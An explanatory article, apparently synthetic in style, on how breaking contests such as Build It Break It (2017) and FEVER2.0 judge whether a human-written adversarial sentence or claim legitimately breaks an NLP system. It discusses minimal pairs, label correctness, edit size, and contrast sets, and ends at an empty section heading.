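# Judging whether a human-written input is a legitimate break of an NLP system

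## What a breaking contest has to judge

A breaking contest tests natural language processing (NLP) systems, programs that work on human language, by setting people to make them fail. Builders submit the systems. Breakers write inputs that they expect the systems to get wrong. The organisers compare each system's answer with the gold label, the answer that counts as correct for that input, and both sides earn points from the result. Researchers took up the format because a system can do well on test sentences that resemble its training data and still go wrong on fairly ordinary ones. Two contests supply most of the evidence on how to judge the inputs: Build It Break It, The Language Edition, from 2017, and the FEVER2.0 shared task of 2019. (A shared task is a research competition in which all the teams work on the same problem.)

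The web page of the 2017 contest, *Build It, Break It, The Language Edition*, gave breakers a sample pair of sentences, the original "I love this movie!" and the edited "I'm mad for this movie!" Both are positive, but a simple system for detecting sentiment might label the first correctly and call the second negative because of the word "mad". If a system does this, the contest has to judge whether the error is the system's fault.

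The "mad for" sentence is probably a legitimate break, but only because it meets three conditions. First, readers of film reviews have to take "mad for" to mean "very keen on". If most of them thought the speaker was angry, the positive label would be wrong and the system right. Second, the sentence has to be something a reviewer might write, since a failure on garbled English is weak evidence of how a system handles reviews. Third, the edit has to be small. Here one phrase replaced another, so "mad" is the likely cause of the failure. If the breaker had rewritten the whole sentence as an ironic paragraph about the sequel, the system might still have failed, but nobody could have said why. If a failure doesn't meet these conditions, the mistake is the breaker's, but the builder is penalized for it.

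### The 2017 contest

Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, trace the contest to a remark at a workshop the year before. Chris Dyer, a panel moderator, claimed that he could construct a failing example for any linguistically naive model, and most of the panellists agreed. The organisers wanted to find out which kinds of sentence a given system can and cannot handle.

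The organisers ran two tasks in parallel. In the first, systems labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The training labels came from crowd workers' ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The organisers labelled ratings below 0.4 "negative" and ratings above 0.6 "positive", and discarded the rest, which left 6,921 training sentences and no neutral ones. Breakers had to label every sentence they wrote as positive or negative, even if neither label fit well.

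The second task was question-answer driven semantic role labelling (QA-SRL), which tests whether a system can work out who did what to whom. The system received a sentence, a verb from it and a question, and had to answer with words from the sentence. In the organisers' example, UCD win a championship "by beating St Vincents in the final", the question is "Who beat someone?" and the answer is "UCD". A breaker could change the phrase to "when they beat St Vincents in the final" and hope that the system would answer "they". That answer is not exactly false, since "they" are UCD, but it counts as an error because the gold label is the name. Breakers could not alter the question, and they had to leave an answer in the sentence. For example, if the question was who fed Parker, they could not turn "Terry fed Parker" into "Parker was fed".

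No outside builder and only one breaker team entered the QA-SRL task, so nearly all the lessons from the 2017 contest concern sentiment analysis. In the sentiment task, four breaker teams tested six systems, three from builders and three that the organisers added.

The contest had a building phase, a breaking phase and a scoring phase. Builders were scheduled to receive training data on April 5 and return their systems' predictions on unlabelled development sentences by May 5. Breakers were to see those predictions on May 8 and submit their own sentences by May 15. They never had access to the systems. Ettinger and colleagues had considered asking builders for their code, but decided to let builders run their own systems. A sentiment breaker could therefore look at how each system had labelled 500 review sentences and form a theory about its weaknesses, but had to write test cases based on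 that theory without trying them on the systems.

For each test case, the breaker picked a sentence from a further set that the organisers supplied (again 500 for sentiment), wrote an edited version, and labelled both. The organisers shuffled all the sentences and sent them to the builders, who ran their systems unchanged and returned the answers. A pair counted as a break if the system got exactly one of the two sentences right. The organisers also made crowd workers' labels available for comparison. But scoring used the breakers' own labels, so the team that gained from a system's error also decided what the right answer was.

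### FEVER2.0

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), short for Fact Extraction and VERification, introduced the underlying dataset of 185,445 short claims. Annotators wrote the claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia and often altering them. A system has to label each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo (Wikipedia does not settle the matter). For the first two labels, it must also return the Wikipedia sentences that justify its answer. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Supporting it requires a sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another, from a different page, that gives the county's rank by population.

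A correct label with missing or partial evidence earned nothing in the first FEVER contest, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, report. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, write the rule out formally for FEVER2.0. Let *y* be the gold label and *ŷ* the system's label. Let **E** be the collection of acceptable evidence sets and *Ê* the set of sentences that the system returned. Then:

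> The answer is correct if and only if *ŷ* = *y* and either *y* = NotEnoughInfo or some set *E* in **E** lies wholly inside *Ê*.

The FEVER score is the share of correct answers. One example is the claim "Lily James has been on TV." One acceptable set of evidence is a single sentence about her part in the television series *Just William*. The other has two sentences, one about her role in *Downton Abbey* and one identifying *Downton Abbey* as a television drama. A system that answers "Supported" but returns only the sentence about her role in *Downton Abbey* has the right label but fails. Most people would accept that answer because they know what *Downton Abbey* is, but the rule requires both sentences.

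This strictness is justified because a system that guesses at random among three equally common labels gets a third of them right, and a fact-checker that cannot produce its source has not checked anything. The baseline system in the first contest labelled 48.84% of claims correctly but had a FEVER score of only 27.45%. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports a wider gap. One breaker team, TMLab, reworded sentences from Wikipedia using terms borrowed from other texts. The eight systems labelled 43.06% of these claims correctly on average, but their FEVER score was zero because no system ever paired the right label with the right evidence. There were only nine such claims, so the percentages could easily have been different, but they still show that a system can "fail" an input whose label it got right.

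Under the evidence rule, a breaker can also make the mistake of leaving a valid sentence off the list of acceptable evidence, and a system that finds that sentence then loses the point unfairly. After the first contest closed, volunteers reviewed evidence that the systems had returned, making 1,003 annotations on 618 claims. They found 308 new evidence sets for claims already labelled Supported or Refuted, and 87 claims labelled NotEnoughInfo that could in fact be supported or refuted from Wikipedia. The organisers had deliberately favoured claims that many systems got wrong, so these figures overstate the problem for the dataset as a whole. That is less reassuring for a breaking contest, because breakers aim to write claims that many systems get wrong.

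FEVER2.0 had three phases. In the first, builders supplied eight working systems, including a baseline and the four best entries from the first contest. In the second, each breaker team could submit up to 1,000 claims, divided equally among the three labels, with evidence where the label required it. The claims had to be absent from the original dataset, but breakers did not have to submit an original sentence alongside each one. In the third phase, teams could use half of the breakers' claims to repair a system, while the organisers kept the other half as a blind test. Only one team submitted a repaired system.

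Breakers in 2019 knew far more about their targets than those in 2017. The organisers hosted all eight systems online, and teams could submit a sample of 50 claims twice a day and see every system's score. This let them drop ideas that barely lowered the scores. Unlike in 2017, the organisers also read every submitted claim and judged whether it was correct, and a breaker's score fell as the share of rejected claims rose.

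### A human label in place of a specification

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) describes the software-security contest that inspired the format. Builders write a program to a published specification. When a breaker reports an ordinary bug, the contest software accepts the report only if a reference program, the "oracle", passes the breaker's test and the builder's program fails it. In one contest, breakers submitted 24,796 test cases, and the oracle automatically rejected 15,314 of them.

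A rejection could mean that the builder's program had behaved correctly, or that the breaker had misunderstood the correct behaviour. The software detected both without debate. Breakers could also challenge the oracle, and then the organisers had to use their judgement, but they could check the oracle against a written specification.

No such program exists for language. One that labelled every film review correctly would win the contest as a builder's entry. The standard has to be what people take a sentence to mean, and people differ. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil (2017), who came first among the breakers, warned in *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* that their judgements "might not always coincide with those of other people". They chose labels by asking whether they would watch the film based on the comment, and whether a five-star rating would be likely to go with it. Both questions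 are sensible, but they can have different answers. One of their edited sentences describes a film whose horrible dialogue and abysmal acting make it "a good deal funnier than you might expect". Many people would watch that film, but few would expect the reviewer to have given it five stars. A team from Ohio State University came second, and in *Breaking NLP*, Mahler, Cheung and colleagues (2017) note that the organisers treated the team's own sentiment judgements as gold.

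FEVER comes closer to having a specification, because its annotators worked from written guidelines. The central instruction was to consider only the selected sentences and ask whether they gave strong reason to believe the claim, or stronger reason to disbelieve it. That still leaves room for interpretation. For example, if the claim is "Shakira is Canadian" and a Wikipedia sentence calls her a Colombian singer, Thorne and colleagues told annotators to prefer NotEnoughInfo, because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were not to use their own knowledge of the world. Many readers would label the same claim "refuted".

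Another claim in the same dataset is that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*. The evidence is a sentence naming Peter Yates as director and D'Antoni as producer, and the gold label is Refuted. But a film can have two directors, just as a person can have two passports. "Refuted" still seems the better answer because the sentence gives D'Antoni a different job, though the advice about Shakira does not obviously support that label. Thorne and Vlachos used this claim to show how a breaker might make new ones by inserting "not", which flips the label to Supported. Any doubt about the original label also applies to the new one.

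Careful people disagree even about ordinary claims. When five annotators labelled each of 7,506 FEVER claims, their agreement was 0.6841 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The dataset's creators also checked 227 examples and found the label wrong in only four, though more had insufficient evidence. These results are respectable for ordinary claims, but breakers look for sentences whose obvious reading is misleading, and people would probably agree less on those.

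An organiser who only counts failures can reward bad inputs. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues compared several automatic ways of generating hard FEVER claims. A paraphrasing program caused the most failures, at 65.64%, but when the researchers read a sample of its output, they accepted only 34% as grammatical, correctly labelled and within the rules of the task. They also point out that earlier work with hand-written test sentences, including that of both 2017 teams above, didn't score correctness, because people who write their own examples can be confident that they are right. That confidence is reasonable for grammar but deserves less trust for labels, given what Staliūnaitė and Bonfil wrote about their own labels.

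An input has to pass several checks. The rules must permit the edit. In 2017 the new sentence had to stay close to a supplied one, whereas FEVER2.0 asked only for a claim that was not already in the dataset. The label must be correct for the new sentence, and somebody has to settle any dispute over it. The wording must also be acceptable, which is hard to test. Mahler and colleagues tried to write sentences that could pass for real reviews, but admitted that they had no empirical way of checking whether they had succeeded. If an input passes these checks and the system gets it wrong, the organisers can fairly count the failure against the system, but they still have to decide how many points it is worth.

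## The minimal-pair rule

In the 2017 contest, every test case was a pair of sentences, so that the organisers could compare a failure on one sentence with a success on the other. Ettinger and colleagues asked that the system get exactly one sentence in each pair right, and that the difference between the sentences be specific enough to identify the cause of the failure. Only the right and wrong answers counted towards the score, and the contest had no step for checking whether an edit was specific enough.

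A pair can turn out in four ways:

| Original sentence | Edited sentence | Break? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | The edit caused no trouble. The system may have understood both sentences, or relied on words that the edit left alone. |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | The edit put in something that the system cannot handle. |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | The edit took out something that the system cannot handle. |
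| Wrong | Wrong | No | The system was already in trouble with the original, so the edit explains nothing. |

One pair from the Utrecht team, Staliūnaitė and Bonfil, shows why a break can go in either direction. The original review says that someone called Bettis has a humourless intensity that is "unnerving", and the breakers changed the last word to "hilarious". They labelled the original negative and the new version positive. Two systems called both sentences negative and so got the edited one wrong. Two others called both positive and got the original wrong. All four gave the same answer whichever word was there, and the direction of the error only shows which way each system leaned. (With two labels, this holds for any edit that changes the correct answer: a system that answers the same way twice gets exactly one sentence right.)

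A system that gets both sentences wrong may have a serious weakness, but the pair doesn't identify it. In another Utrecht pair, the original sentence praised a director's "moments of staggering emotional power". The edited sentence brought in emotional pain, and the breakers still counted it as praise. Two systems that count short word sequences got the original right and the edited sentence wrong, so "pain" is the likely cause. A third system labeled both sentences negative. Because it got the original wrong without "pain", its second error is weak evidence about that word.

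Mahler and colleagues, the Ohio State team, found that most of their double failures seemed to come from two neural systems answering "neutral", which was not one of the contest's labels, rather than from anything in the English. That answer was always wrong, so those systems failed both halves of the pair and avoided a break.

### Making a pair

The organisers supplied the original sentences to keep breakers within the domain and style of film reviews, and to give the systems a reasonable chance. They also encouraged breakers to add a short rationale explaining the change in each labelled pair. Utrecht's rationale for the Bettis pair was that "funny" can be positive or negative, and Ohio State described one of its own edits as sarcasm with a single cue. Two other teams generated their edits with software and filtered them by hand. The sample pairs that Ettinger and colleagues print from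 those two teams have no rationale. This isn't surprising, because a program that swaps words to fool a sentiment model doesn't start from a hypothesis about English, so the reader has to supply one.

On the contest's web page, *Build It, Break It, The Language Edition*, the organisers told breakers to keep the new sentence as close to the original as possible. They suggested that anyone unsure whether an edit was small enough ask whether they had "a sense of what specifically I could conclude about the system's linguistic capacity" if the system handled the first sentence but not the second. This test fits the purpose of the rule better than a word count would. But it relies on breakers to judge their own theories, and someone who has just written a sentence to expose a weakness will usually feel sure of what it exposes.

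The organisers added that they used the term minimal pair "more broadly than standardly used in linguistics". *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives an older sense of the term, in which a minimal pair is two words with different meanings that differ by a single sound. Such a pair proves that the two sounds are distinct in that language. In the study of grammar, as *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) explains, a minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of which is acceptable.

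*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives a stricter definition. A grammatical string and an ungrammatical one form a minimal pair if someone trying to express the message that the grammatical string most probably expresses would have to make exactly one error to produce the ungrammatical string. "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerge" are not a minimal pair, because the second string needs several errors. In the paper's toy example, three grammatical strings and five ungrammatical ones give fifteen pairs with matching meanings, but only seven are minimal.

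Counting errors is possible in the toy example because it lists every string and the errors that connect them, but nobody has such a list for film reviews. Both sentences in a contest pair should also be good English, and the edit may change the meaning, the tone or the facts that a reader needs to know. So the contest had to use the much looser standard of "specific enough" instead of the grammarian's "exactly one error".

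The one firm limit in the question-answering task was that the answer had to remain a span of the sentence, meaning an unbroken run of its words. This ruled out changing "Terry fed Parker" to "Parker was fed". Without the limit, a breaker could have taken any sentence that a system handled, deleted the answer, and been certain of a break, since no span would then be correct. "Parker was fed by Terry" keeps the answer and would be a fair test of whether the system handles the passive. But the limit also meant that the contest could not test whether a system can detect that a sentence doesn't answer the question.

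### What a failure on a real pair would show

Ohio State's best-known pair starts with a sentence from a review, which describes a "bizarre (and sometimes repulsive) exercise" that is "a little too willing to swoon in its own weird embrace". The breakers replaced "a little too willing" with "just willing enough" and changed the label from negative to positive. All six systems labeled both sentences negative. Ettinger and colleagues concluded that the systems could not infer the positive effect of "just … enough" in a negative context.

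That seems mostly right, since the edit changes only the phrase that reverses the judgement. But "bizarre", "repulsive" and "weird" are in both sentences, so a system that just adds up unpleasant words would call both negative without taking account of the phrase. Getting the original right is therefore not evidence that a system understood "too willing". In another Ohio State pair with the same construction, the film *Stealth* goes from "just too dumb to make the grade" to "just dumb enough to make the grade", and five of the six systems got the new version wrong. "Dumb" is again in both versions. The failures show that the phrase did not outweigh the negative words around it, which is slightly weaker than showing that the systems could not interpret it in any context.

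The Utrecht team's sentence about a director called Lawrence is harder to interpret. The team changed "Someone has to save us from Lawrence's onslaught of cinematic dross" to "Lawrence is someone who has saved us from an onslaught of cinematic dross." Staliūnaitė and Bonfil say that the two differ minimally in their words but completely in their syntax, and that the syntax determines who the saviour is. Ignoring word endings, ten of the original's eleven words reappear in the edited version. A system that labelled both sentences negative would probably be relying on "onslaught" and "dross" without accounting for who did what to whom.

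Still, the edit changed two things. Lawrence went from culprit to saviour, and the rescue went from something that has to happen to something that has happened. Either change might cause a system to fail. A breaker could have changed only the roles by writing "Lawrence has to save us from someone's onslaught of cinematic dross", but it is unclear whether that sentence praises Lawrence, so it has no clear label.

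Ohio State had the same difficulty with a review of *The Break-Up*. The original calls the film "a grim excuse for a romantic comedy" and describes it as an hour and 45 minutes with two unpleasant people at a miserable time in their lives. The edited version calls it "a grimly compelling horror film" and leaves the rest unchanged, and the label becomes positive. The idea was that misery, a fault in a romantic comedy, may be a virtue in a horror film. Five of the six systems got the new sentence wrong.

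Mahler and colleagues put this pair among those where they "simply changed" the genre, but they also removed the insult "excuse for" and added the compliment "compelling". Changing the genre alone wouldn't have worked, since "a grim excuse for a horror film" is still an insult. With the added compliment, a system might fail by giving "compelling" too little weight despite full knowledge of horror films, or succeed by giving the word a lot of weight without any such knowledge. A failure on this pair is therefore consistent with a lack of genre knowledge but can't establish it.

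The University of Melbourne team submitted a pair in which reordering the words of a sentence about something "meaty and muscular" changes its label from positive to negative. Three systems got only the edited sentence right, one got only the original right, and two got both wrong. The pair therefore broke four systems, but Ettinger and colleagues found it hard to say why because the changes were too diffuse. Reordering creates several new word combinations at once, and any of them might have caused the error.

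Even a tiny edit can leave the cause of a break in doubt. Ohio State put quotation marks around "terrific" in the sentence "Russell is terrific as coach Herb Brooks" to make it sarcastic. The team submitted two pairs of this kind, and both broke all six systems. The systems may have failed to detect the sarcasm, or the quotation marks may have been removed before the models ran. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil had also fooled every system by adding the grade "A+" to the end of a scathing sentence, and they suspected that the systems filter such characters out of their input. If a builder's software strips quotation marks, the model receives the same sentence twice. The builder then has a real bug to fix, but it is in the software that prepares the input rather than in how the model handles sarcasm.

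### Measuring the size of an edit

When the organisers reviewed the submissions, they found that some breakers had changed their sentences significantly, in ways that might not fit what the organisers had in mind. They did not say how many. For later contests, they proposed a clear and concrete definition of a minimal pair and an outside review to confirm that each submitted pair was permissible. They also considered letting breakers write both sentences themselves, as long as the sentences stayed within the domain. This could make the edits more precise, even though it would give breakers more freedom. The Ohio State team, for example, could have written two short reviews that differed only in the genre.

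A concrete definition might set a maximum distance between the sentences. The usual measure is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) divides this by the length of the longer text and multiplies by 100, so that long and short texts are comparable. With whole words as the unit, three of the 2017 pairs come out as follows:

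| Pair | Word edits | Longer sentence | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a little too willing" / "just willing enough" | 4 | 18 words | 22% |
| Lawrence and cinematic dross | 6 | 13 words | 46% |
| Romantic comedy / horror film | 6 | 31 words | 19% |

The measure counts the Lawrence pair as a large edit, which is reasonable. But it also counts the genre edit as the smallest of the three, because most of that long review is unchanged. A 20% limit would admit the genre pair and reject the "just willing enough" pair, even though the rejected pair is much easier to interpret.

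The Melbourne team tried to build size into its method. Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), in *BIBI System Description*, state the breaker's aim as a formula, in which *x* is the original sentence, *h*(*x*) the edited one, *l* the correct label (0 or 1) and *L* the system's loss, a number that falls as the system gets closer to a given answer:

> Minimise *L*(*h*(*x*), 1 − *l*) + *α* · distance(*h*(*x*), *x*)

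The left-hand term pushes the system towards the wrong label, and the right-hand term penalises each change, with *α* setting the size of the penalty. Solving this directly tended to produce nonsense, so the team had the program learn which words to remove from a sentence, with a penalty for each removal, and then look for substitutes such as synonyms. People corrected small grammatical errors and threw out sentences with wrong or ambiguous sentiment. Only 42 pairs remained from the 521 supplied sentences. A penalty on the number of words does not limit the number of possible explanations, however, and the organisers chose a Melbourne pair as their example of a diffuse change.

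More recent work on counterfactuals, edited inputs that change the answer, has similar trouble with the word "minimal". *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses edit distance and similarity of meaning, and cautions that a good score does not prove that no smaller edit exists. It also measures the share of changes that fall on words human annotators had marked as evidence for the label. This check would be useful in a breaking contest because it would catch edits outside the part of the sentence that matters, but it would miss the genre edit, which changes two things about that part.

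Researchers can measure true minimality when the inputs are simple enough. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses tabular data, finds the closest input that would flip the model's decision, and reports how much further away the model's own proposed edit lies. Nobody can search all English sentences this way. The comparison also depends on what changes the *model's* answer, whereas contest judges need to know what changes the correct answer.

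The alternative is to ask people. For *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators judged whether each edit to a scientific paper was minimal, whether it was plausible, and whether it affected the paper's soundness. This is close to the outside review that the 2017 organisers wanted. The annotators disagreed most about edits to conclusions (40%) and findings (33%). In their comments, they attributed this to ambiguous changes such as inserting the word "significant", which a reader can take as a statistical claim or as ordinary emphasis. They disagreed about the effect of this edit even though they could all see that it was only one word long.

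The title of *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* gives contest organisers today a reason to be cautious about handing the review to language models, even though it would be cheap. The models that check the pairs are of the same kind as the models under test, so they may reject a good pair because they share the weakness it exposes.

### Contrast sets and revised reviews

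Two later projects asked people to make small edits to existing test items, without a contest. Gardner and colleagues had experts, usually the people who had made the dataset, edit its test items in "small but meaningful ways" that typically change the correct answer. They call the edited items around one original a contrast set. Formally, a contrast set is any sample of inputs *x′*, with their correct labels, whose distance *d*(*x*, *x′*) from the original *x* is less than a limit *ε*. They leave *d* unspecified because they found it more useful to rely on the experts' judgement of what was similar but meaningfully different.

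They also wanted small edits because a small edit leaves any accidental clue to the original answer in place while changing the correct answer, so a system that relied on the clue will fail. An edit can serve this purpose even if it changes several things at once. In one of their film reviews, a complaint about a director becomes praise. The premise goes from "promising" to "perfect", the gags go from "copious" to "hilarious", and a failure to connect with the audience becomes a deep connection. A system that still calls this review negative is clearly wrong, but we can't tell which of the changes it missed.

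No separate group checked the size of the edits. Gardner and colleagues did check whether the edited examples were harder for people, by testing themselves on examples their teammates had written. On film reviews, they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. On Quoref, a reading task that involves working out whom a passage refers to, their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%. They call human performance "comparable" on all four datasets they tested, which seems too generous for Quoref, given the drop of nearly seven points.

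In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, the text remained coherent, and there were no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision over four weeks and rejected about 2%, because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They don't list excessive editing as a reason for rejection.

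Two workers revised each review, and the researchers measured overlap as the share of positions edited by either worker that both had edited. The average was 25.5%, with 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and 16.2% for the longest. Both workers had been told to change only what was necessary, but they mostly changed different things. Part of the reason is that the revised review also had to be coherent, which can require further edits. A worker who turns "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into one of the wildest also has to raise the rating from 3 stars to 8, or the review contradicts itself. The low overlap also suggests that a text of any length has many adequate edits, and often no single minimal one.

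These projects also scored related items differently from the contest. Gardner and colleagues use *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which the system gets every item right, including the original. For a set with one edited item, that is the share of pairs in the top row of the four-outcome table. BERT, a language model they trained to classify film reviews, was right on 93.8% of the original test items and 84.2% of the edited ones, but it got both right in only 77.8% of the pairs. The remaining 22.2% includes both breaks and double failures. Combining them makes sense for measuring how often a system can be trusted around a given example, since a double failure is no better for the user than a single one, but a contest meant to measure the effect of the edit has to count them separately.

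Larger sets are also harder to pass, so consistency scores from sets of different sizes are not directly comparable. The sets for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, averaged almost five edited items each. A system can do quite well on the individual items and still fail many sets.

Kaushik and colleagues report accuracy on the original and revised reviews separately. One of their neural classifiers fell from 79.3% on the originals to 55.7% on the revisions. The revisions were much harder for it, but these figures don't determine the break rate. If the classifier got the original right in every pair where it got the revision right, the break rate would be 23.6%. If it got both right in as few pairs as possible, the rate would be 65%. To find the actual rate, an organiser has to keep the two answers to each pair together.

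Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) object in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that small edits produce simplistic changes. They generated looser rewrites of film reviews and found that training on these improved sentiment classifiers, in some settings by more than training on hand-made revisions did. But their objection concerns training data, and a classifier can learn from a varied example even if no one knows which of its words mattered. The purpose of a breaking contest is to find out which words mattered.

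### One pair and a general weakness

A single break is weak evidence that a system can't handle a construction, because even a perfectly targeted pair can break a system by chance. Suppose a system gets 80% of sentences right and its errors are unrelated to the edits. The chance that it gets exactly one of two sentences right is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. A system that guesses at random breaks on half of all pairs. The 80% figure is realistic for 2017, since Li and colleagues report average F1 scores (a measure related to accuracy) of 0.75 to 0.84 on the original sentences in the four breakers' sets.

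It helps if several systems fail on the same pair, though less than one might expect. Ettinger and colleagues found that on most successful pairs the systems tended to break together, probably because they had learned from similar data and shared blind spots, or because the sentence had some other difficulty that affected them all. If six such systems made their errors independently, all six would break on a given pair only about once in a thousand times. When all six fail on "just willing enough", the evidence still comes from a single sentence.

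The remedy is more pairs with the same construction and different words around it. Ettinger and colleagues said they would want several pairs per phenomenon before being confident in their conclusions. Mahler and colleagues agreed, but said they had not managed this because many of their edits needed a particular idiom or construction that few of the supplied sentences had. They found it difficult to write 100 pairs of any kind.

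Grammar benchmarks are far larger. The English benchmark BLiMP has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 types of contrast, according to *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which describes a Romanian benchmark with about ten hand-written pairs per construction. Templates make BLiMP's size possible, but someone still has to check that the pairs work. For BLiMP, people judged five pairs of each type, and a majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of them. Having many pairs also doesn't rule out every rival explanation. Adjusting for sentence length or word frequency can change the results, so if an edit always adds a rare word, the pairs may be testing how the system handles rare words.

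Gardner and colleagues tested whether a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, could tell what a prepositional phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. They made 150 such pairs by changing a noun phrase, and the parser got both sentences right in only 17.3% of them. It almost never changed its analysis when the noun phrase changed. Failure on a single pair could be chance, but this result across 150 pairs is good evidence of a general weakness.

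A system's right answers on minimal pairs are harder to interpret than its wrong ones. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a system is wrong near a given example but can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can test every nearby sentence. In one of its unsuccessful pairs, the Ohio State team changed "This is one of the worst movies of the year" to "This is not one of the worst movies of the year" and labelled both negative. Every system gave the same labels. The systems may have correctly handled the second sentence as faint praise, but more likely they responded to "worst movies" both times. The team later decided it should have left such pairs out.

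### Single claims in FEVER2.0

FEVER2.0 dropped the pair and judged each claim alone, so the organisers did not have to decide how large an edit could be. Breakers could write about any suitable fact in Wikipedia, including facts that a system can only establish by combining two pages, without having to find a supplied sentence that differed by one phrase. A system that failed on a whole class of claims could also be penalised, whereas under the pair rule it escaped a penalty if it failed on the original as well.

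No system earned a point on TMLab's nine reworded claims. The rewording may have made the search for evidence fail, but the pages may have been hard to find anyway, and nobody can tell without plainly worded versions of the same claims for comparison. A breaker could have provided that comparison by starting from a claim in the original dataset, as with the negated claim about *Bullitt*. Anyone could then run a system on both versions. The rules didn't require this, and a claim with no counterpart earned just as many points.

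## Checking that the label is right after the edit

A pair that differs by a single word can still produce an unfair result if the breaker mislabels the edited sentence. In Build It Break It in 2017, breakers could make edits that changed the correct label or preserved it, and the instructions gave an example of each. Replacing "horrible" with "wonderful" in "Every actor in this movie is horrible" changes the label from negative to positive. Replacing "love" with "mad for" preserves the label, because both sentences are positive. The organisers thought the "horrible" pair might be too easy, since even a crude system would probably label both sentences correctly.

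Label-preserving edits catch systems that react to an irrelevant change, and label-changing edits catch systems that miss a relevant one. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call these opposite faults fickleness and obstinacy. Let *f*(*x*) be the system's answer to a sentence *x*, and *O*(*x*) the correct answer. Suppose the system gets *x* right and a breaker edits it into *x′*. Then:

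The system is fickle if editing the input *x* into *x′* changes its prediction but not the correct label, so that *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) although *O*(*x′*) = *O*(*x*). It is obstinate if the edit changes the correct label but not its prediction, so that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) although *O*(*x′*) ≠ *O*(*x*).

Whether a system breaks can depend on whether the edit changes the label. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything breaks on every label-changing pair, as does any system that gives the same answer to both inputs. On a label-preserving pair, the always-positive classifier gets both inputs right or both wrong, and neither outcome is a break. A breaker who wrote only label-preserving pairs could therefore never break this classifier, even though it is useless.

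Ohio State's results look rather like this. Mahler and colleagues submitted 99 pairs, of which 87 changed the label and 12 kept it. The 72 pairs that broke more than half of the systems all changed the label. The always-positive classifier would have broken on all 87 label-changing pairs, or 88% of the total. The six real systems broke on 72.6% of pairs on average, which isn't much better. Even that figure overstates how well they did, because two of them sometimes avoided a break by answering "neutral" to both sentences.

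The 12 pairs are not good evidence that the systems understood the text. Mahler and colleagues think their label-preserving edits left enough evidence of the original sentiment for most systems to answer correctly, which is plausible, but a system that is insensitive to small edits would also do well on label-preserving pairs and badly on label-changing ones.

Label-preserving pairs can still work. The Melbourne team took a sentence that calls a film the kind of "unexpected delight" one hopes for and replaced those words with "thrill". Both versions are plainly positive, but according to the predictions Ettinger and colleagues published, one system switched from positive to negative and another from positive to neutral. A label-changing pair could not have shown that these systems reacted to a change that should have made no difference.

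Repairing a system against only one kind of edit may make it worse at handling the other. Chen and colleagues tested this on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the language model BERT in three ways, then attacked each version by replacing words with synonyms, which should usually keep the label, and with antonyms, which should usually change it.

| Training | Synonym attacks that succeeded | Antonym attacks that succeeded |
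|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| With synonym swaps | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| With synonym and antonym swaps | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Training on synonym swaps made the model less fickle but somewhat more obstinate. Training on both kinds of swap reduced both faults, so reducing one doesn't have to make the other worse. These figures depend on the swaps having the expected effect on the label, and Chen and colleagues admit that they sometimes don't. For example, a sentence that begins "the weather is great" and then says we should go out and have fun still recommends outdoor activities after "great" becomes "bad". The experiment would count a model as obstinate for keeping its answer, even though the answer is still right.

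### How a wrong label creates a false break

The same mistake can happen in a breaking contest. Suppose both sentences in a pair are positive, but the breaker claims that the edit made the second one negative. The table compares what the contest should record with what it does record.

| System's answers (original, edited) | With the true labels (positive, positive) | With the breaker's labels (positive, negative) |
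|---|---|---|
| Positive, positive | No break | Break |
| Positive, negative | Break | No break |
| Negative, positive | Break | No break |
| Negative, negative | No break | Break |

One wrong label reverses the verdict in every row. The system in the top row is right about both sentences, but the contest records it as broken. In the second row, the edit causes the system to give a wrong answer, but the contest doesn't count this as a break because the breaker made the same mistake.

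The opposite error is similarly harmful. If the edit changed the sentiment but the breaker says it didn't, the contest penalises a system for detecting the change. If the breaker gets both labels wrong, however, the break count stays the same, because swapping right and wrong answers leaves a system that had exactly one right answer with exactly one.

Testing more systems doesn't protect against a false break, because a wrong label counts against every system that gets the sentence right. When all six systems fail on a pair, they may share a weakness, or the breaker may have mislabelled a sentence that all six got right. You can't tell which from the systems' answers alone. Ettinger and colleagues reviewed the submissions, found some of the breakers' labels "questionable", and warned that unreliable labels distort the assessment of builders.

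### Three debatable labels

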